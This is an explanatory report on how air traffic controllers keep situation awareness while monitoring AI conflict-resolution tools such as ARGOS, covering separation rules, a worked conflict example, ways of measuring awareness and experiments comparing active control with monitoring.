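# Air traffic controllers' situation awareness when an AI tool resolves conflicts, and how to measure it

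## How conflicts are resolved, and what changes when a tool does it

Air traffic control keeps aircraft safely apart and their flow orderly. Tower controllers handle take-offs and landings. En-route controllers handle most of the journey in between, working in teams that each look after one block of airspace, called a sector. Software already warns these controllers when two aircraft are going to come too close. Newer software also works out how to keep them apart, and in some simulations it sends the instruction directly to the aircraft. A controller who only watches such software must still step in when it errs. That takes situation awareness, a correct grasp of where the aircraft are, what their positions imply and what will happen next. Testing whether a controller still has it requires knowing what the job involves and which parts the software takes over.

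### Separation and conflict

*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes en-route work as managing aircraft through climb, cruise and descent, which involves keeping them separated, sequencing them and arranging their handover to the next sector. Two people commonly share a sector. The planner agrees with neighbouring sectors where and at what level each aircraft will cross the boundary, and the executive controller gives pilots instructions by voice or data link.

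Separation minima are the smallest distances the rules permit between two aircraft. Trainees at NATS, the British air traffic control company, learn minima of 5 nautical miles (NM) horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026, *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*). A breach occurs only when both distances are too small at once, so one aircraft may pass directly over another if they are at least 1,000 feet apart vertically, and two aircraft may share a level if they stay at least 5 NM apart.

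A good controller does more than respect those numbers at each moment. NATS instructors teach a fail-safe method, in which the controller tries to leave the aircraft in a state that stays safe even without further instructions. A trainee who wants to climb one aircraft through the level of another first climbs it to 1,000 feet below the other and leaves it there until the two have passed, so that they stay separated even if the radio fails.

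A conflict is a predicted breach of the minima. To find one, the controller or the software projects each aircraft's path from its position, speed, course and planned level changes, and looks for pairs that would come within the minima. A resolution is the change of level, heading, speed or route that removes the conflict.

### A worked example

Aircraft A and B both fly at flight level 350, roughly 35,000 feet, at 480 knots, which is 8 NM per minute. Their paths cross at a right angle. With the crossing point at (0, 0) and distances in nautical miles, A starts at (−60, 0) and flies east, while B starts at (0, −64) and flies north. After t minutes A is at (−60 + 8t, 0) and B at (0, −64 + 8t). The distance d between them follows from Pythagoras:

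d² = (60 − 8t)² + (64 − 8t)²

This sum is smallest when 8t is 62, halfway between 60 and 64, so t = 7.75 minutes. Each bracket then has a size of 2, so the distance at the closest point of approach is d = √8, or about 2.8 NM, well below the 5 NM minimum.

The breach begins earlier, at about 7 minutes 23 seconds, and ends at about 8 minutes 7 seconds. These times come from writing s for 8t − 62, which turns the formula into d² = 2s² + 8. Setting d to the 5 NM limit gives s² = 8.5, so s is about −2.92 when the aircraft enter the limit and +2.92 when they leave it. At t = 0 the two aircraft are almost 88 NM apart, and nothing about them looks urgent on a radar display.

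A third aircraft, C, starts from (−68, 0) and flies east behind A at the same speed, but at level 360. It is 1,000 feet above A and B and conflicts with neither, though it limits what the controller can do about them.

| Instruction | A and B | B and C | A and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Breach from 7 min 23 s, closest 2.8 NM | 1,000 feet apart | 1,000 feet and 8 NM apart |
| B descends to level 340 | 1,000 feet apart | 2,000 feet apart | No change |
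| B climbs to level 360 | 1,000 feet apart | Breach from 7 min 53 s, closest 2.8 NM | No change |
| A climbs to level 360 | 1,000 feet apart | 1,000 feet apart | Same level, 8 NM apart |

Descending B solves the problem. Climbing B also resolves the conflict with A, but it creates a new one with C that has the same geometry and occurs half a minute later. Anyone who checks only A and B will find the two instructions equally good. Kent and colleagues point to this weakness in resolution tools that apply a standard manoeuvre without projecting its consequences far enough, since resolving one conflict may cause a worse one later. Their own rules-based agent, Mallard, tests a manoeuvre by simulating the whole sector again, and tries another if the first creates a conflict with a third aircraft. It projects up to an hour ahead, and applies the fail-safe idea by also simulating 15 minutes in which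 no aircraft receives any instruction.

B has to be at level 340 before 7 minutes 23 seconds. If it descends at 1,000 feet per minute, it must start by 6 minutes 23 seconds, and the instruction has to go out before that because pilots take time to respond.

A small error in the projection can show a conflict that won't happen or hide one that will. A reaches the crossing point after 7.5 minutes and B half a minute later. If wind delayed B by about another 23 seconds, with both aircraft crossing at their usual speed, they would pass 5 NM apart and there would be no conflict. Designers therefore require more separation the further ahead the software projects. Hendrickx, in *Advanced Automation in ATC at EUROCONTROL Maastricht UAC*, lists the separation required by ARGOS, a prototype resolution tool: 5 NM now, 6 NM at one minute ahead and 8 NM at eight minutes. Under that rule, sending A up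 to level 360 would only just meet the requirement, since C follows exactly 8 NM behind.

### Three levels of automation

European trials of resolution tools, including those of the research prototype TAPAS, distinguish three levels: support, proposals that the human approves, and automatic action that the human monitors. *Flight-Based Control Allocation* (De Rooij, Tisza and Borst, 2024) places similar steps on a longer scale, ending with a computer that needs no supervision.

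At the support level, the software marks A and B as a conflict and may also display when and how closely they will pass. The controller has to resolve the conflict, and the warning alone is not enough to do that. The controller must also know about C, because the screen may not link it to the conflict, as well as which levels are free and what the next sector's controller expects of B. Doing this work keeps the controller's picture of the traffic current, at least for aircraft that need attention.

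When the tool proposes and the human approves, the screen might display "B descend to level 340". The controller can accept with one click, but accepting for good reasons takes nearly the same knowledge as before: what the conflict was, whether level 340 is clear along B's path, and whether B can still meet its agreed exit level. If the tool made a bad proposal, such as level 360, only a controller who had C in mind would refuse it. Approval may therefore save less effort than expected. De Rooij and colleagues observe that checking whether a proposal is feasible may take a controller as much analysis as solving the problem from scratch, or more.

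At the automatic level, the tool sends B the instruction and the controller monitors, so the conflict can arise and be resolved without the controller noticing. But to intervene in time, the controller needs to know that A and B were going to meet, that the tool's solution is for B to descend, whether B has begun to descend, and that after about 6 minutes 23 seconds a descent at the ordinary rate comes too late. If the tool fails to detect the conflict, the controller has no action to check and must take over the tool's task of projecting the traffic to find A and B.

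ARGOS's developers have tried to design around this difficulty. ARGOS belongs to the Maastricht Upper Area Control Centre, which the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL runs for the upper airspace over Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and part of Germany. Hendrickx, who heads development there, contrasts two routes to full automation. In the first, software takes over more and more functions for all traffic, and controllers eventually end up monitoring highly automated decisions. In the second, which Maastricht chose, software takes full control early, but only in a restricted setting that engineers then widen. ARGOS is meant to keep "basic" traffic apart by itself and to help controllers make and carry out decisions about complex traffic. De Rooij and colleagues describe basic flights as those that need little attention, such as high overflights, and complex flights as those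 that need several level changes or may interact with several other flights.

The centre set out early how much the controller would know in each case. In EUROCONTROL's *OPS & Automation Strategy* (2019), a set of slides, the controller of complex traffic is "fully in the loop" and aware of every decision and action. With basic traffic under full automation, the same controller is "barely in the loop" and not aware of all of them. The planners defended this by pointing out, fairly, that controllers do not follow every aircraft at every moment today either. They also claimed that ARGOS would be able to bring the controller back into the loop when necessary, but that is a prediction about human performance, and the slides report no test of it. The slides also list questions that the display should let a controller answer, such as why an aircraft is on a heading instead of flying direct to its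 exit point, what rate of climb the software assumed when it picked a solution, and whether any two selected flights are free of conflict. The second early version included an "answers window".

Controllers still have some monitoring to do when traffic is divided by flight, because a flight delegated to the computer can conflict with one they kept. De Rooij and colleagues call these mixed conflicts and expect them to be awkward, because controllers probably know less about the flights they have delegated and would need that knowledge to solve the conflict by hand. In their exploratory simulation, six working en-route controllers started with a fixed division of flights between themselves and the software, and could take flights back or hand more over. Almost all of them changed the division. The researchers attribute this partly to the software's limited abilities and poor feedback, so results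 from six people using an early system cannot settle whether dividing traffic by flight works. The controllers' behaviour does suggest that assigning flights one by one, without regard to which will conflict, misses something they care about.

### What is in use in late 2026

The most visible deployment of AI in air traffic management is a US planning system that does not resolve conflicts between aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) system, called SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories), is meant to prevent congestion by coordinating schedules and trajectories before aircraft depart, according to *MODERN SKIES* (2026), the FAA's June announcement of the contract. Limited operations began on September 21 with flights at the three main Washington-area airports. On November 10 the FAA announced that it was extending the system to the airspace of all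 22 American en-route centres.

*FAA expands SMART air traffic tool* (Pope, 2026) describes how the tool's recommendations reach local facilities. Specialists in Washington review data from about 200 streams covering weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and staffing, and send scheduling advice to the national command centre in Virginia. The command centre passes the advice to the facilities concerned, where local managers decide whether to act on it. By the FAA's count, the system helped to reroute 180 flights in its first seven weeks, fewer than four a day, saving an average of 10 minutes each.

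The FAA fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes software that identifies "potential conflicts before they occur". Here "conflicts" means clashes between schedules, weather and capacity, hours or days ahead, and the fact sheet leaves the separation of aircraft to controllers. SMART may change how many aircraft reach a sector at once, but it will not resolve a conflict between two aircraft by descending one of them. *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) reports that more than two dozen members of Congress asked the agency in October to suspend the first rollout until it had explained its safety evaluation, training and oversight, and that the November announcement did not address their questions about testing and training.

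Carvell and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that no system in use anywhere automates the controller's decisions about separation. They said the tools in service identify possible conflicts and predict flight paths but do not suggest what to do. They offer this as background and cite no survey, so the worldwide claim rests on their knowledge of the field. EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet* supports the claim for Maastricht, describing the aids available to controllers there as limited to detecting conflicts.

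Carvell and colleagues name ARGOS as the closest anyone has come, but add that it is not in operation and that it finds solutions with heuristics (hand-made search rules) rather than the latest AI methods. Machine learning has a supporting role in the plans, where Hendrickx lists trained models that estimate an aircraft's speed and rate of climb or descent. The project began as a way to automate the quiet hours between one and three in the morning, and EUROCONTROL still gives night traffic as its example of when the system might carry out its own solutions. Daytime would be harder because climbing and descending flights made up 80% of the centre's traffic, by its own 2019 figure, and few of those would fit the description of a basic flight. As of early December 2026, there had been no announcement that ARGOS was in service.

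Other resolution tools are in the laboratory. In Project Bluebird, NATS works with the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute on software agents that control simulated British traffic. Carvell and colleagues tested two of these agents, one built on rules and one on optimisation, on an adapted version of the exercises used for trainee controllers, and instructors graded each half-hour run. The grades measure how well the software controls traffic. They leave out human factors, so they give no information about a person who has to monitor the software. In June 2026, NATS was presenting Bluebird at its research laboratory, alongside a discussion of how simulation builds confidence in such tools before deployment (NATS, 2026).

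Unmanned Airspace reports on a simulation in the European project JARVIS in which eight en-route controllers, each with more than ten years' experience, separated traffic over three days under different arrangements. In one, they had conflict detection alone. In another, they also received resolution advice from an AI tool that had learned from real controllers' decisions. In a third, the advice came from a method based on expert judgement. This design compares the first level of automation with the second, and it can separate the effect of receiving advice from the effect of its source. SESAR, the European air traffic research programme behind the trial, considered it too early to give even provisional results.

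## What an accurate picture consists of

A tool that resolves nearly all conflicts leaves controllers few to miss, so the number they miss is a poor measure of what they know. Researchers therefore try to measure controllers' knowledge of the situation directly. They first have to decide what a controller ought to know, which psychologists and engineers have argued about since the term "situation awareness" (SA) spread in the late 1980s.

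### Perceiving, comprehending, projecting

The most widely cited definition of situation awareness comes from Mica Endsley, an engineering researcher. *Situation Awareness Information Requirements for En Route Air Traffic Control* (Endsley and Rodgers, 1994) applies its three levels to controllers. Level 1, perception, means taking in the relevant facts, such as each aircraft's identity, position, altitude and speed, the weather and pilots' requests. Level 2, comprehension, means understanding what those facts together mean for the controller's goals. Level 3, projection, means predicting how the situation will change in the near future.

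In the example of aircraft A, B and C, suppose four minutes have passed without anyone acting. A controller with level 1 SA knows that A is 28 NM west of the crossing point and B is 32 NM south of it, both at flight level 350, and that C is at flight level 360, 8 NM behind A. With comprehension, the controller also understands that A and B are converging at the same flight level and that C blocks the one above. With projection, the controller foresees that A and B will breach the minima in about 3 minutes 23 seconds, and that climbing B would bring it into conflict with C. A controller could recite all the level 1 facts and still overlook the conflict between A and B, because they are more than 42 NM apart.

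To find out what en-route controllers need to know at each level, Endsley and Rodgers interviewed eight controllers working as instructors at the FAA's academy. They broke the job into goals, the decisions each goal requires, and the information behind each decision. Their list includes whether the right aircraft received an instruction (level 1), how long an aircraft will take to reach its assigned altitude (level 2) and how a change of route would affect the number of potential conflicts (level 3). The list covers what controllers would ideally like to know and doesn't rank the items by priority, so it can be used to write test questions but not to set a pass mark.

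Asking controllers only about positions and altitudes would miss most of what goes wrong. Endsley and Rodgers cite an earlier analysis of controllers' operational errors, in which 14% involved misidentified information on the radar display and 47% involved "inappropriate use of displayed data". They assign the first group to level 1 and the second to levels 2 and 3.

SA can also lapse. In one near-collision, a controller knew that two airliners, a DC-10 and an L-1011, might conflict, but became absorbed in secondary tasks and didn't follow the situation or mention it to the controller taking over. One of the pilots avoided the collision at the last minute with a manoeuvre that injured 24 people. The first controller might have scored full marks on an SA test five minutes earlier.

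### Awareness as a continuous cycle

Cynthia Dominguez, a US Air Force researcher, put more weight on how people keep their knowledge current. In her paper in *Situation Awareness* by Vidulich, Dominguez and colleagues (1994), she compared fifteen published definitions and combined their common elements into a new one. She defined SA as continuously extracting information from the surroundings, integrating it with earlier knowledge into a coherent mental picture, and using that picture to direct further perception and anticipate events.

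Dominguez acknowledged that Endsley's work describes perception as active and cyclical, but noted that Endsley's formal definition leaves this out. The two definitions lead to different tests. Under Endsley's, a researcher can pause the simulation, ask what the controller knows and compare the answers with the simulator's record. Under Dominguez's, the researcher also needs to find out whether the controller looks at the right aircraft at the right time. For instance, after the tool tells B to descend, a controller with an accurate picture checks B's altitude when the descent should have begun, and notices if it has not. Dominguez did not present her definition as the true one, and quoted two workload researchers who had written that definitions are "not correct or incorrect, but rather more or less useful".

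### What controllers mean by "having the picture"

Controllers talked about "having the picture" long before psychologists studied situation awareness (SA), and they dread losing it. *The Development of Situation Awareness Measures in ATM Systems*, written for EUROCONTROL by Jeannot, Kelly and Thompson (2003), drew on interviews with nine controllers at two French centres, six of whom also trained colleagues on the job. These controllers recognised good SA in someone who anticipates events, can predict which aircraft will call next and detects mismatches. The signs they gave of failing SA were answering pilots more slowly, contradicting earlier messages and having to check the same information several times. In separate interviews, an instructor at EUROCONTROL's training institute defined SA as "what you need to know not to be surprised".

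That definition suits monitoring a tool, because a controller who is startled when B starts to descend has clearly missed something. A lack of surprise is weaker evidence, because a controller who expects nothing in particular from B may not be surprised by anything it does, and one with a confident but mistaken picture will be surprised only when it is late to act. In the opening chapter of *Situational Awareness in Complex Systems*, a conference volume edited by Gilson, Garland and Koonce, the consultant Lloyd Hitchcock argued that faulty pictures cause far more trouble than missing ones. A test should therefore record wrong answers separately from "don't know".

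Older studies summarised by Jeannot and colleagues, many of them French, show that controllers' picture of the traffic is selective. Controllers think about aircraft in pairs and remember relations, such as which of two is higher, more readily than individual values. When they misreported an aircraft's position or altitude, they usually gave the value it would have a little later, for example in two minutes. Strict scoring would count this as a failure of perception, although it comes from projecting the aircraft's movement well. German researchers found that experienced controllers build their picture from less but more relevant information than novices do. The number of facts a controller can recall is therefore a doubtful measure of how good the picture is.

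Hitchcock also worried that comparing a controller's picture with the experimenter's assumes that the experimenter's is correct. Even altitude depends on whether one measures it from the ground or from sea level. The problem is more practical for projections, because a controller may correctly foresee that wind will delay B enough to avoid the conflict the simulator forecasts. The experimenters therefore have to decide beforehand whether to score projections against the forecast or against what later happens.

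### The traffic, the problem and the tool

Endsley and Rodgers drew up their list before controllers had tools that choose resolutions. Their summary includes equipment malfunctions but not the planned actions of software. One of the definitions Dominguez collected, written for pilots, includes "automation awareness", meaning knowledge of who is in charge. A controller who monitors a resolution tool needs to know this as well as the traffic, which problem the tool is solving and how, and what state the tool is in.

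Suppose that at four minutes the tool instructs B to descend to level 340, and B will descend at 1,000 feet per minute. The table lists what the controller should know about each object of awareness.

| | The traffic | The problem and its intended resolution | The tool's state and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | A and B are at level 350 and C is at 360; where each is heading and how fast | The tool has detected a conflict between A and B and sent B to level 340; B's pilot has acknowledged | The tool is working, has current data and is in charge of B |
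| Comprehension | A and B are converging, C blocks level 360 and level 340 is free | The descent will put B 1,000 feet below A | Which aircraft the tool checks for conflicts, and what rate of descent it has assumed |
| Projection | If nothing changes, A and B will breach the minima at 7 min 23 s | B should reach level 340 at about 5 min; a descent that starts after 6 min 23 s is too late | Whether the tool will act again or alert the controller if B stays at level 350 |

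A poorly worded question can mix these up. "What level will B be at in three minutes?" may not test projection, because a controller who sees "340" beside B on the display can answer it without knowing that A exists. A controller may also work out that A and B will conflict without knowing whether the tool has detected the conflict. If the tool has missed it, the right answer to "What is the tool doing about A and B?" is "nothing", and a controller who gives that answer knows to step in. A single total score would hide these differences, because good knowledge of the traffic could offset complete ignorance of the tool.

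### What looks like awareness

Trials often measure workload and trust as well as situation awareness. Jeannot and colleagues wrote for EUROCONTROL's project on controllers and automation, which treats the three as separate factors that affect one another.

Workload is the effort the job demands, and part of that effort goes into SA. *Situational Awareness in the Commercial Aircraft Cockpit* argues that pilots can achieve SA only through active attention and inference, which take considerable mental resources. A tool may therefore reduce workload by removing the effort that kept the controller informed. A controller who never noticed A and B converging may also report an easy session, so low workload does not show that SA is intact.

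Trust is the willingness to rely on the tool, and acceptance is the willingness to use it or adopt its proposals. A controller can trust the tool to keep A and B apart without knowing that they are on course to meet, and that trust may be justified. Another controller may know exactly what the tool has planned for B and why, but reject the plan because turning A would suit the next sector better. The first controller would then have a higher acceptance rate than the second, despite knowing less.

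Attention supplies the information for SA but doesn't guarantee SA, since a controller can look straight at B and not register that its altitude has changed. SA is also distinct from skill. Endsley and Rodgers point out that even the most experienced controller can make a wrong decision if their picture is wrong, while an inexperienced one may understand the situation but not know what to do about it. Dominguez left the word "ability" out of her definition, although five of the fifteen used it, because a capable pilot can still lack SA on a particular flight.

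SA is hardest to distinguish from a general mental model of the tool. A mental model is lasting knowledge of how something works, for example that the tool simulates the whole sector again before it sends an instruction. Endsley, quoted by Jeannot and colleagues, defines SA as the current state of the mental model. A controller may have got top marks in an exam on the tool and still not know that it stopped receiving data about C a minute ago. Questions about how the tool generally works will not reveal that gap.

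### Three hard cases

A controller may know every aircraft's position but not know that the tool has just told B to descend. At four minutes B is still at level 350, so the controller is right about where every aircraft is. Endsley and Rodgers would still find a gap at level 1 of situation awareness, because their list includes the instructions that aircraft have received. The gap leads to a wrong projection, which could do harm. If the controller sees A and B converging and sends A down to level 340, the two aircraft will be at the same level again and will pass 2.8 NM apart, as they would have if nobody had acted. Under Dominguez's definition, it also matters how soon the controller looks at B again and corrects the mistake.

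In the second case, the tool proposes "B descend to level 340", and the controller accepts without having seen the conflict. The decision is right and the traffic stays safe, but on either definition the controller lacks SA of the problem, because they have not connected the descent with A. They would probably also have accepted "B climb to level 360". Counting correct approvals in a trial cannot reveal this unless the tool sometimes proposes something wrong.

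The third controller remembers little but can find any fact on the display within a second. This controller would do badly on the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which hides the display and asks for facts from memory, but well on the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), which leaves the display visible and times the answers. Jeannot and colleagues explain that SPAM is based on the idea that situation awareness can consist of knowing where to find a piece of information.

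There is a good case for that idea, since a controller gains nothing by memorising a call sign that is always on the screen. But the experimenter's question also tells the controller what to look for. At work, the controller has to think to check whether anything is above B before the tool climbs it towards C, and that requires already having some picture of the traffic. Richard Mogford, who studied trainee controllers, suggested that some data must stay in memory, some can be looked up when needed and some can be ignored. On that view, a controller can look up B's exact speed but must already know that A and B are a pair to watch.

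### Is it only a name for good performance?

Suppose A and B breach the minima and an investigator concludes that the controller had lost SA. If the only evidence for the loss is that the controller missed the conflict, the explanation only restates the event.

In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) make this kind of objection to several popular concepts in the study of human error. Their main example is complacency, which people often blame when someone relies too heavily on automation. They argue that such "folk models" replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into measurable parts. They add that no evidence could prove these models wrong, and that people easily apply them to situations they were never meant for. They recommend putting less emphasis on inferred states of mind and more on characteristics of performance. In the example, researchers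 would record when the controller checked B, called its pilot or gave an instruction, without claiming to know what the controller was aware of.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in defence of situation awareness, workload and trust. They cited many experiments on all three, and argued that researchers can measure them through behaviour, bodily signals and people's own reports, with computer models as a supplement. They also held that the three are distinct from performance and that evidence could prove claims about them wrong.

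How well this reply works depends on when the evidence of SA was gathered. Jeannot and colleagues cite a study of 85 operational errors, in which controllers in error-prone sectors tended to be less aware that an error was developing. Every controller in that sample had already made an error, so the study cannot show how often unaware controllers avoid errors. Collecting the evidence before the outcome avoids this circularity, because the result could then go either way. For example, an experimenter could ask controllers at four minutes which aircraft will pass closest to B, then have the tool fail to send its instruction and time how long each controller takes to step in. If those who answered "A" stepped in no sooner than the others, the question would have failed to measure anything that helps controllers intervene.

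In *Measuring Situation Awareness in Complex Systems*, Salmon, Stanton and colleagues compared three ways of measuring situation awareness (SA) in people doing a military planning task: questions asked while the task was paused, self-ratings afterwards, and interviews about critical incidents. Only scores on the questions asked during pauses correlated significantly with performance, and no two methods correlated significantly with each other. They concluded that the methods were in effect measuring different things. A report that a tool "improved SA" therefore gives readers very little information unless it also states which questions the controllers answered.

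### Awareness in teams and systems

So far this section has treated SA as one person's, but two controllers usually share a sector. Stanton, Salmon and Walker's *State-of-the-science review of Situation Awareness Models* describes how Endsley and others extended the three levels to teams. Team SA is the degree to which each member has the awareness their own duties require, and shared SA is the degree to which members have the same awareness of what they all need to know. When the tool sends B down, the executive controller has to know that B will pass below A. The planner has to know that B may reach the boundary 1,000 feet below the level agreed with the next sector. Both need to know B's new level, but only the executive needs to follow the descent minute by minute. Under this model, a tester would question the two controllers separately and compare their answers only on what both need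 to know.

Stanton and colleagues favour a more radical view, distributed SA, which treats awareness as a property of the whole system of people and devices. Each part has its own view of the situation, and passing information between parts keeps these views compatible, though they need not be identical. Their example is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The cockpit systems had no correct airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew did not know why. *Broken components versus broken systems*, a reply to a critical article by Dekker, concludes that systems, not people, lose SA.

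Researchers who hold this view have to trace how information moves as well as question people. In the example, they would check whether the tool's detection of the conflict appeared on the controller's display, whether B's pilot acknowledged the instruction, and whether the planner learned of the new level in time. If the executive controller did not know that B was descending, they would look for where that information failed to get through.

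For a controller who must be able to step in, however, a good result for the whole system can be misleading, because the system may have all the necessary information only because the tool has what the controller lacks. If the tool then fails to detect A and B, that information is missing just when the controller needs it. Stanton and colleagues themselves recommend matching the theory to the problem, and consider models of individual SA suitable where the task is stable, has accepted standards and concerns individual people. Separation has a fixed numerical standard, and a particular person has the duty to intervene. That person's own knowledge therefore has to be tested, even if the information exists elsewhere in the system. The system view is most useful afterwards, for working out why the person lacked the knowledge.

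## Why monitoring a tool may weaken the picture

Human-factors researchers call someone "out of the loop" when they supervise an automated process instead of running it, and many expect that person's situation awareness (SA) to suffer. *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation to Prevent Out-Of-The-Loop Phenomenon in Air Traffic Controllers* describes the effect as a lack of attention, a loss of SA and a loss of skill. These need separate evidence because attention can lapse within minutes, and SA with it, while skill fades over months or years.

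### The out-of-the-loop argument

The argument that monitoring a tool weakens the controller's picture of the traffic has several steps, each open to dispute. A controller who works out that aircraft B should descend learns about aircraft A, B and C along the way. If a tool makes the decision, the controller no longer needs to learn any of this. If the tool is nearly always right, the controller also has little reason to check it and gradually watches less closely. When the tool does miss a conflict, the controller has to find and resolve it with a poor picture of the traffic.

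Some research supports the idea that controllers build their picture of the traffic by making decisions. Willems and Truitt (1999), in *Implications of Reduced Involvement in En Route Air Traffic Control*, trace the idea to Hopkin, who argued in 1988 that taking part in a task matters more for memory and understanding than researchers had thought. They also cite laboratory experiments in which people remembered what they had done themselves better than what others had done for them. Strybel, Vu and colleagues (2011), in *Metrics for Operator Situation Awareness, Workload, and Performance*, report simulations in which pilots, controllers or automation had the main responsibility for separation. SA was highest when pilots had this responsibility, and the extra duty did not raise workload.

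Willems and Truitt also cite contrary evidence from 1990s experiments that took away flight progress strips, the slips on which controllers record each flight's details. Without them, controllers' thinking stayed as good or improved. But the controllers still made the decisions and were spared only the handling and writing, so the experiments are evidence against the view that any activity helps, and much weaker evidence against the narrower claim that making decisions helps. Making a decision may also help only with the aircraft involved. For example, working out B's descent teaches the controller about A, B and C, but perhaps nothing about the rest of the sector.

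Even if monitoring removes the need to process the traffic, it may do no harm. *Humanwashing* (2026) distinguishes a control loop, in which a person acts on the system, from an information loop, which keeps the person informed. A controller can leave the control loop and stay in the information loop, since the traffic is still on the display. The tool may even help, because a controller who doesn't have to work out B's descent can spend the time on other traffic, such as aircraft about to enter the sector. The controller might then know a little less about A and B but much more about the rest of the traffic.

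This objection can be tested because the two accounts predict opposite results in busy traffic. Controllers have the least attention to spare when the sector is full, so a tool should free the most attention then. If controllers use that attention to follow the traffic, monitoring should compare best with active control in a full sector. If the picture depends on making decisions, monitors should fall furthest behind in a full sector, because they have the most aircraft to track and no decisions that require them to do so.

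People find it hard to keep watching for something that rarely happens. *Rostering in Air Traffic Control*, a review of research on controllers' shifts, cites studies of supervisory tasks in which performance fell after 20 to 30 minutes, and others in which it took two hours to fall. A more recent review, *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk*, lists slower responses "when automation handles routine tasks" as one form of attention lapse.

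Checking less may still be sensible on average. If a tool missed one conflict in a thousand and a sector had ten conflicts an hour, the controller would face a miss about once in 100 hours of work. Checking every decision during the other 99 hours would take time from other duties. But the habit of checking less leaves the controller badly prepared when the tool does miss a conflict.

Even if all this is right, it shows only that the controller's picture becomes poorer in general. To intervene, the controller has to know about the particular pair of aircraft the tool has missed. A controller who had stopped keeping track of speeds and call signs, but still looked for aircraft converging at the same level, could find that pair in time.

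### Controllers watching recorded traffic

In the 1990s, researchers could not yet study controllers with a mature resolution tool, so they had them watch traffic that somebody else was separating. Endsley and Rodgers (1997), in *Distribution of Attention, Situation Awareness, and Workload*, showed 20 controllers at the Atlanta en-route centre re-creations of 14 real errors from that centre in which aircraft had breached separation minima. Four controllers watched each re-creation, which covered the ten minutes before the breach. The researchers stopped it two minutes before the breach and again when the breach occurred. Each time, they blanked the screen and had the controllers mark the aircraft on an empty map and answer questions about each one. This variant of SAGAT measured SA directly.

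There were 12.9 aircraft on average, and the viewers reported 67.1% of them. For the aircraft they reported, they gave the right altitude 59.7% of the time, heading 48.4% and speed 28.0%. They picked out only 23.2% of the aircraft that were still carrying out an instruction. This may be the most worrying figure for someone monitoring a tool, because it covers knowledge such as whether aircraft B has started its descent.

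The viewers seemed to do much better on separation, identifying 86.2% of the pairs that had breached the minima or were about to. Having more aircraft on the screen lowered most of the other scores but not this one. Endsley and Rodgers conclude that viewers under pressure gave up detail to keep track of separation. But the results for the second stop alone, when the breach had already happened, also average about 86%. At the first stop, two minutes earlier, none of the four viewers named the pair in ten of the 14 cases. The high score therefore seems to reflect recognising a breach more than foreseeing one. Some of the breaches may have resulted from instructions given after the first stop, in which case nobody could have foreseen them at that point.

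Every participant watched the traffic rather than controlling it, so the experiment cannot show how much watching reduces awareness. Endsley and Rodgers compare their results with an earlier study of trainees who were actively controlling simulated traffic. The trainees got 82% of headings and 73% of altitudes right, although one would expect them to know less than qualified controllers. That fits the argument that monitoring weakens the picture, but the comparison is loose because the people and the traffic were different. The Atlanta recordings also all showed situations that had gone wrong, with about 50% more aircraft than the centre usually had in a sector.

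### Controlling and monitoring compared

Willems and Truitt tested 16 fully qualified controllers from 12 American en-route centres. Each controller learned an invented sector and then worked four half-hour scenarios, controlling the traffic in two and only monitoring it in the other two. In each role, one scenario was quiet, with a new aircraft about every two minutes, and one was busy, with a new aircraft every minute. When monitoring, the controllers watched a recording of a session that an expert had controlled. During each scenario, the researchers asked each controller six SPAM questions by telephone. Three were about the present, such as which of two aircraft was higher, and three were about the future, such as which of two aircraft would reach a certain point first.

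Monitoring made a clear difference only in busy traffic. When controllers monitored busy traffic, they took about twice as long to answer questions about the present as they did in the other three conditions. The freed-attention objection predicts the opposite, as Willems and Truitt point out. The result is probably less certain than their statistics suggest, because the SPAM tests have 47 degrees of freedom where most of the other analyses have 15. The tests therefore appear to treat each controller's three answers as coming from three different people.

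After each scenario, the controllers also had to put the aircraft labels back beside the right position symbols. They placed fewer correctly after monitoring, although this tests memory, which is only part of SA. They reported less workload when monitoring but rated their overall SA about the same in both roles, so if the slower answers do reflect a poorer picture, the controllers had not noticed the loss.

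Controllers' eyes moved from object to object more predictably when they monitored busy traffic than when they controlled it. Willems and Truitt suspect that events on the screen drew controllers' gaze during monitoring, whereas controllers working the traffic searched for specific information. If so, monitoring breaks the cycle Dominguez described, in which a controller's existing picture of the traffic guides where they look next.

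Metzger and Parasuraman made a similar comparison in *The Role of the Air Traffic Controller in Future Air Traffic Management* (2001), but measured how early controllers noticed conflicts. According to *Active Control versus Passive Monitoring in Air Traffic Control*, a 2026 summary of the experiment, 14 certified controllers took part, though the 2001 paper's abstract gives 18. They detected and resolved conflicts when they were active controllers, but only clicked a button to report them when they were monitors. In both roles they handled moderate traffic, averaging 11 aircraft, and dense traffic, averaging 17.

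Monitors did not miss significantly more conflicts than active controllers. The share of missed conflicts rose with traffic density, from 14.73% in moderate traffic to 65.18% in dense traffic. But monitors noticed conflicts later, on average 197 seconds ahead compared with 251 seconds for active controllers. Monitoring delayed detection by 117.5 seconds in dense traffic and caused no delay in moderate traffic. These averages presumably exclude conflicts that nobody reported, so the figure for dense traffic would be based on about a third of the conflicts. Controllers remembered few altitudes in either role, 16.67% when controlling and 6.25% when monitoring, and the difference was marginal.

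In the example of A and B, a controller who noticed the conflict at five minutes could still send B down at the ordinary rate, but one who noticed it two minutes later would need a faster manoeuvre.

Neither experiment involved a resolution tool. Both modelled "free flight", a plan that would move responsibility for separation towards pilots and not necessarily towards automation, according to the National Academies' *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998). The monitors in these experiments also had no way to change what happened. Willems and Truitt deliberately kept their instructions vague, and point out that controllers knew pilots would follow the controllers' plans only by chance. A controller with a duty to step in has more reason to plan, and might use the freed attention in a way these monitors did not.

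### Removing only the search for conflicts

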